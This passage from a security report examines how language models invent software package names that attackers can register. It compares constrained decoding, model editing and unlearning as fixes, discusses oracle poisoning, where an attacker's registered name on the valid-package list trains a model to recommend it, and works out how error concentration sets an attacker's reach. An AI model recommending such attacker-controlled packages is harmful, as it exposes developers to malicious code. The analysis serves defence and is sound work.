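They also found that retrieval was less reliable than the 2024 results implied. Across five small models, retrieval reduced the share of invented names by at most 2.6 percentage points, and for one model the share rose slightly. Self-checking did better than retrieval on four of the five. They counted only names in installation commands, which may partly explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

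### Blocking invented names while the model writes

PackMonitor itself takes a different approach, called constrained decoding. It leaves the model unchanged but restricts which tokens the surrounding software can pick.

Before the model starts, PackMonitor turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of permitted spellings. It then scans the model's answer for a Python installation command. When the model begins a package name, PackMonitor checks each possible next token and sets its probability to zero if no listed name begins with the resulting spelling. It allows the name to end only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

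The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token t in A is:

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over all u in A

Suppose the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, and the model had written "num". It might give "bers" a probability of 50%, "py" 30%, "ba" 10% and all other tokens 10%. PackMonitor would allow only "py" and "ba", whose probabilities would rise to 75% and 25%.

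In tests on five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, PackMonitor reduced the share of invented names in installation commands from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. PackMonitor builds the map once, in about four seconds, and then loads the saved version in less than a tenth of a second.

The result is zero by design, because the model can't finish a name that isn't on the list. But if PackMonitor blocks the name the model would have written, the model may instead name a real package that does something else. Liu and colleagues found no change in HumanEval scores, but those problems require short functions rather than installation commands, so PackMonitor had little opportunity to interfere.

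The tested version also covers only one kind of command in chatbot answers, not import statements, package lists or the actions of coding agents. Extending it to other package managers should be straightforward, since each has its own list of names. But using it requires control over how the software picks tokens, which model makers and people who run open models have but ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't.

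### Editing a small part of the model

Model editing changes the model itself, but much less than full fine-tuning does. In the July 2026 study, Liu and colleagues (a different team from PackMonitor's) edited the model by training small additions to five of its weight matrices.

The method, called BOUND, starts with 50 prompts and the real and invented names the model gave in response. It selects the matrices that most affect how strongly the model favours the beginnings of the invented names over those of the real ones.

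The training aims to make real package names more likely, make invented names less likely, and keep the model's other behaviour close to the original. All three goals were necessary. Without the first, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%, because the models mostly stopped naming packages. When either of the other two was removed, more than half of the names were invented.

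That result also shows why the rate of invented names is not enough to judge a method. In one comparison, the researchers fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same 50 prompts and asked it for installation commands. It named no packages, real or invented.

BOUND takes little time and storage to apply. On the researchers' hardware, finding the matrices and training the additions took less than two minutes, and the additions occupied 731 kilobytes. HumanEval scores changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points. But the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented names fell by a relative 34% in installation commands and by much less in written programs.

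### Training the model to unlearn its inventions

Adaptive unlearning, which Spracklen and colleagues introduced in *LLM Ghostbusters*, keeps looking for new inventions as it trains them away. It works in a loop:

1. The model answers a set of programming prompts and says which packages it would use.
2. A program compares the package names with a saved copy of PyPI's list. It labels every token in the answer as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or other text.
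3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the other text close to what the model would have written before.
4. The model trains on the same answers several times before it writes new ones.
5. When a prompt no longer produces inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

The training minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties:

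L = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other text)

The penalty is high when the model gives a real name a low probability or an invented name a high one. An early version had no penalty for other text, and the model became much worse at programming.

The researchers started with 20 prompts that produced many invented names. After unlearning, the share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% in one with 16 billion. The average score on four coding tests rose by 1.6 points for the smaller model but fell by 4.2 points for the larger one. The researchers suggest that unlearning may be less precise in the larger model because it uses only part of its network for each token.

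With no rewording of the prompts, the smaller model still invented 10.7% of the names. Six rewordings reduced this to 3.9%, but ten reduced it only to 6.3%.

The 40 test prompts were not used in training, but each was a rewording of one of the 20 original prompts. The results therefore show that unlearning still works when the prompts are reworded, but do not establish that it works equally well for new programming tasks.

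This table summarizes the three newer methods. Each study used its own prompts and counting rules, so the percentages aren't comparable across methods.

| Method | Models tested | Invented names before | Invented names after | Change in coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Five, about 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3.25% to 8.39% | 0% | None |
| Model editing | Three, about 7 to 8 billion | 44% | 15% | −1.4 to +0.6 points |
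| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek, 7 billion | 21.23% | 2.56% | +1.6 points |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek, 16 billion | 27.75% | 6.13% | −4.2 points |

None of these studies tested the large commercial models that most people use. Those models make these errors less often to begin with, and only the companies that own them can edit or retrain them.

### When the attacker's package is on the list

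All three newer methods need a list of valid names. If an attacker registers an invented name before the model maker copies the registry's list, the copy will include that name as a real package. The effect depends on the method.

Constrained decoding still lets a model choose a package name that an attacker has registered, and can even make that choice more likely. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of choosing a real package, a 40% chance of choosing an invented name that an attacker has registered, and a 40% chance of choosing an invented name that nobody owns. If the three names begin with different tokens, blocking the unclaimed name raises the chance of choosing the attacker's package to 67%. Liu and colleagues state that PackMonitor's guarantee depends on the package list being correct, but they discuss errors and missing packages rather than attackers.

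Unlearning could do more harm, because it would train the model to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. The oracle is the program that labels names as real or invented. They warn that nothing in the training process would reveal this, and advise model makers to inspect the list for malicious registrations before using it.

The form of model editing that Liu and colleagues tested gives some protection against attackers who register invented names. They counted a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cutoff, so the training would still suppress a name that an attacker registered later. But the rule does not exclude older malicious packages, and it also suppresses genuine packages first released after the cutoff.

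Retrieval and fine-tuning can have the same weakness, depending on which packages are on the list they use. The retrieval system from 2024 used only popular packages, so a new squat would have needed many downloads to be included. Self-checking relied on the model's own knowledge instead of a list, but it was the least effective of the three on both models.

None of these studies measured what happens when the list contains an attacker's package. The closest evidence is from Churilov, who found that about 1% of the invented names had owners within six months. Churilov concludes that the conditions for oracle poisoning occur, but rarely.

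That count measures how many names would have changed from invented to real if the list had been updated after six months. It does not measure how much training on the new list would change a model's recommendations, or what a determined attacker could achieve by registering the most common names. Researchers could test the effect safely by marking some invented names as real in a private copy of the list and repeating the training.

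In the meantime, model makers can use an older copy of the list, which excludes recent squats just as a minimum package age does. But the model then can't recommend recent packages either. In July 2026, PyPI had about 150,000 more names than the copy PackMonitor used.

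## Does making errors more consistent make them easier to exploit?

If two models invent names equally often, the one that repeats the same names is easier to exploit, provided an outsider can claim those names. But models rarely differ only in this way. An attacker's gain depends on how often a model makes errors, how those errors are spread across different wrong names, and how many of those names other models also give. Improving one of these can make another worse.

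### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Imagine that a person who weighs 70 kilograms tries two scales. One always reads 72. The other reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Every reading on both scales is two kilograms off, but the first scale's error is all bias and the second's is all variance:

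average squared error = bias² + variance

This gives 2² + 0 = 4 for the first scale and 0² + 4 = 4 for the second. Averaging many readings corrects the second scale's error but not the first's.

Package names can't be averaged, so researchers look at whether a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask a fixed model the same question many times. On multiple-choice questions, bias is the tendency to pick one wrong option repeatedly, and variance is the tendency to switch between options.

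An attacker benefits only from errors that lead to names the attacker has registered. If each answer contains at most one invented name, the number of such errors is

errors met = requests × error rate × share of errors on the registered names

When the attacker registers the model's most common wrong names, the last factor is the concentration of the errors. This table applies the formula to three imaginary models that each answer 1,000 requests.

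| Model | Errors | Different wrong names | Errors met by 1 registration | By 10 | By 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 50 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Repetitive | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Repetitive but more accurate | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The most accurate model makes the fewest errors, but a single registration can exploit 20 of them, compared with only one of the scattered model's errors. With more than 20 registrations, the scattered model becomes riskier. Registration is free, so the difficulty for an attacker is knowing which names to claim and registering them in bulk without attracting attention.

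Repetition also makes invented names easier for attackers to discover. A name that appears in 5% of answers has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 100 similar requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). For a name that appears in 0.1% of answers, the chance is about 10%.

A model can answer each question consistently and still spread its errors across many names. If it gives a different wrong name for each of 50 questions, but always the same name for the same question, its errors are perfectly predictable. An attacker would still need to register all 50 names to exploit every error.

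### Temperature and unlikely tokens

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike, but in tests by Spracklen and colleagues, models also invented fewer names at lower temperatures. At the highest temperatures, the open models gave more invented names than real ones. Changing the temperature is therefore a poor way to test the effect of consistency alone.

Low temperatures probably also made the remaining errors more repetitive. The experiment measured only the error rate, not the repetition, so it doesn't show which temperature leaves an attacker with the fewest victims.

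Discarding unlikely tokens did not make invented names rarer in the same study, and it can help an attacker even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose users ask a model two questions, 100 times each. For the first, the model recommends a real package 60 times and an invented one 40 times. For the second, it recommends a real package 40 times and a different invented one 60 times. The model makes 100 errors in total, and if an attacker has registered the second invented name, 60 of those errors recommend the attacker's package.

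If the software always picks the most likely name instead, the model always gets the first question right and the second wrong. It still makes 100 errors, but the attacker can now exploit all of them.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, found the reverse pattern when they asked models to recommend skills for agents. They ran 4,000 prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, and the share of invented names hardly changed. In the examples they describe, the model paraphrased the skill's function differently when the temperature changed, but never gave its real name. Randomness apparently spread the errors across more names without making them less frequent. The study did not measure how many names an attacker would need to register at each temperature.

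### Similar error rates with a different spread

The repository tests by Spira and colleagues offer the clearest comparison. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each named the wrong owner for one recent project in all 100 runs. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong address 98 times, while Gemini's most common wrong answer appeared nine times. The owner's name in GPT-5.2's answer was available for anyone to register. An attacker who registered it could have controlled the address in 98 of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and at most nine of Gemini's.

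A second project shows why the name also has to be available. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each repeated a single wrong address in all 100 runs. GPT-5.2's address named an account that nobody owned. Claude's named the account of Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project, so no stranger could have exploited the error.

These are different models, so something other than consistency could also affect how exploitable they are. The comparisons cover only two projects, picked here because they show the contrast. For each pairing of a recent project with a model, 100 runs produced between 1 and 91 different addresses.

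Skills show a similar contrast on a larger scale. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven systems. For each prompt that produced an invented name, they counted how often the most common one appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 7.8 times out of 10 on average, and the open models 1.5 to 2.0 times. Yet Sonnet's hallucination rate in the main survey, 49.4% of distinct names, was within the open models' range of 27.5% to 62.0%. Those rates count each name once, however often a model gives it, so they can't be used directly in the formula above.

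The study also estimates that registering 25 names would cover 63% of Sonnet's invented recommendations, and registering 50 would cover 96%. Real users would probably make more varied requests. Each prompt in this test ran ten times, so a name that the model reliably gave in response to a single prompt could count ten times. In the main survey, which used 15,000 different prompts, Sonnet invented 2,982 different names.

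Outside security, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) comes closest to holding the error rate fixed while consistency varies. It tests two of Meta's Llama models on multiple-choice medical questions, changing only the order of the options. Both models answered about 35% of the questions correctly, but reordering the options changed the older model's answer to 61% of the questions and the newer model's to 31%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in consistency. However, the test doesn't include an attacker, and a wrong medical answer can't be registered the way an invented package name can.

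No published study appears to have varied the spread of one model's errors while holding its error rate fixed, and measured how many errors an attacker could exploit. The formula already gives the result for an attacker who knows every name. An experiment could show how much of that advantage remains when the attacker has to learn the names from one set of questions and the victims ask a different set.

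Hallucinations can also become more frequent and more concentrated at the same time. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) reports this for agents that use manipulated skills and concludes that hallucination rates alone do not fully describe the risk.

### When different models make the same error

If several models invent the same name, an attacker can reach users of all of them by registering it once. Suppose that five models answer 200 requests each and err on 5% of them, and that each model gives the same wrong name every time it errs. Registering one name would exploit up to 50 errors if all five models share it, but only 10 if each model invents a different one. Names that all five models in Churilov's survey invented made up 42% of the mentions of invented names, although outsiders could not have registered some of them.

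*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in one ranking and 42% in the other. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

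More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies. In the first ranking, which covered 71 models, agreement was more than 5 percentage points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. In the second ranking, which covered 349 models, the company mattered more. Agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company, compared with 1 point for the same increase in accuracy.

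More accurate models may agree more often partly because the questions they still get wrong are mostly ones where one wrong option is especially plausible or the answer key itself is wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong options, while a model can invent any number of package names. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often two models would invent the same package.

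Better models can also share fewer errors overall even if they give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong. If two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share an error on 10% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on four fifths of those, they share an error on only 4%.

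When models share errors, checking one model's answer against another's is also less useful. Yuan and colleagues found that 92.8% of the distinct invented skill names each came from only one of the 12 systems in their survey. Accepting a name only if at least two systems gave it would have removed those inventions, but also more than half of the real skills. The same rule would probably remove a smaller share of invented packages, because the models in Churilov's survey shared so many errors.

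### The older debate on monoculture

Computer security had a similar debate two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. They compared this dominance to a monoculture, a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they argued that only a greater variety of software could prevent "massive, cascading failures".

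Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later pointed out flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that variety costs money and requires expertise, and that one system run by experts can be much safer than two run by people who know them less well. *Software Monoculture*, another version of the essay, adds that two systems provide only limited variety.

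Both objections apply to language models. A company that gives half its developers a different model has to learn the weaknesses of both models, and it gains little if the two produce the same invented names.

Monoculture can do harm even without an attacker or a sudden failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

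If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own independent ranking, it would often still get its first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that losing this advantage can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if neither used it.

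The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when the competitor that hires first has a less accurate ranking. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Later work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that a shared algorithm can combine several independent ones, and finds that this combination performed best in the cases it compares, slightly ahead of separate algorithms at each firm.

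These hiring models are only an analogy, because nobody in them is trying to exploit the shared mistakes. But they show that a tool can be better for each user and still leave users as a group worse off. In slopsquatting, an attacker can choose to exploit a mistake because many people will receive it.

### Do errors become more systematic as models improve?

Hägele and colleagues asked most of their models each question at least 30 times and calculated the share of error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence. On general-knowledge questions, larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 made fewer errors. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Across tasks, errors varied more when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

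Naming a package for a common task takes few steps, so it probably resembles the easy questions. If so, better models would invent fewer names but repeat the ones they still invent more often. A coding agent's errors over a long task might vary more. Nobody has tested either prediction on package names.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with very little variance and even less bias, which would count as highly incoherent although it is almost never wrong. Concentration has the same limitation, so a model whose few errors all fall on one name may still be safer than one with many scattered errors.

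*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the study's experiments are not enough to establish its conclusion about whether advanced AI will consistently pursue the wrong goals. That question is much broader than whether models repeat invented names.

In one of the experiments, combining several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. A coding tool that asks a model several times and keeps the most common package name would similarly remove many one-off inventions and keep the repeated ones, which are the most useful to an attacker.

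### Why predictable errors can also be safer

A model with concentrated errors can still be the better choice if it makes few enough of them. In the first table, the most accurate model is already safer than the scattered model against 50 registrations, but it would have to cut its errors from 20 to 1 to be as safe against a single registration.

Predictable errors are also easier to prevent. A registry that blocks one name protects every user of the model that always invents that name, but prevents only a fiftieth of the errors from the model that spreads them evenly across fifty names. Model makers can train a model not to produce a name they have already seen it invent.

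*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls systematic errors the most productive to work on because a single fix resolves many of them. Random errors have no common cause to fix. The guide puts hallucinations in a third category, but a recurring invented name can be blocked once for everyone, much like a systematic error.

The same knowledge helps attackers, so it matters who acts first. Defenders have to block every common name, because an attacker needs only one they missed. But defenders often have time, since only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data had owners within six months.

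Some automatic checks are worse at catching consistent errors. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods that flag an answer as doubtful when the model seems uncertain. The methods' scores separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones in 11 of 12 tests, but right answers from wrong ones in only six. A model that always gives the same invented name may be scored as certain, so checking names against a list of known bad ones would be more reliable for these errors.

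The same study found that giving models relevant documents reduced errors and made some of the remaining ones less consistent, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Retrieval may have the same effect on invented package names, although the study tested factual statements instead.

Inconsistent errors also break installations and waste time. Ganesh and colleagues warn that when a model's answers vary, they confuse even experts and let people pick the one that suits them. A name that a model invents only once can also become common if people copy it, as happened with react-codeshift.

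### Randomness as a defence

If repetition helps attackers, a model maker could make the model's answers less predictable. In practice, this randomness affects correct answers as well as wrong ones. Randomising only the wrong names would require software that could recognise them, and that software could block them instead.

Raising the temperature can make an attacker's package appear in fewer answers or in more, depending on the question. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier temperature example are package names. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities change from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 47%, 33% and 19%. If an attacker owns the first name, the share of answers that name the attacker's package falls from 60% to about 47%. But if the first name is the real package and the attacker owns the second, that share rises from 30% to about 33%, and the model gives the right answer less often.

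Extra randomness therefore protects users on questions the model usually gets wrong but exposes them on questions it usually gets right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states as a general principle that more randomness does not always push security in the same direction.

Ordinary temperature settings may not add enough variety. Some domains that attackers later registered had appeared at every temperature Unit 42 tried. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a model's code was less varied than the code in its training data, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve this.

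Game theory supports randomness in other kinds of security. In a security game, a defender with too few guards decides where to send them, and an attacker who knows the defender's habits chooses a target. If one guard protects two equally valuable gates on a fixed schedule, the attacker always goes to the unguarded one, but if the guard picks a gate by coin flip each day, the attacker meets the guard half the time.

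That argument assumes that the attacker can choose only one gate and that the defender loses nothing by guarding either one. Neither assumption holds for a model that recommends packages, because an attacker can register many names at once, and a randomly chosen package is usually worse for the user than the one the model would have recommended.

Kim and colleagues also mention a 2024 game by Raghavan in which adding noise to a model's answers can help the players. The players gain by giving different answers from their competitors, so the game doesn't represent defence against an attacker either.

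The assumptions fit better when a registry has to decide which new packages to inspect. If it inspects only packages from new accounts, an attacker who learns the rule can avoid inspection by using an old account. Inspecting a random 10% of all new packages would remove that certainty. An attacker who published 20 packages would face an 88% chance that at least one was inspected (1 − 0.9²⁰), and discovering one could lead the registry to the rest.
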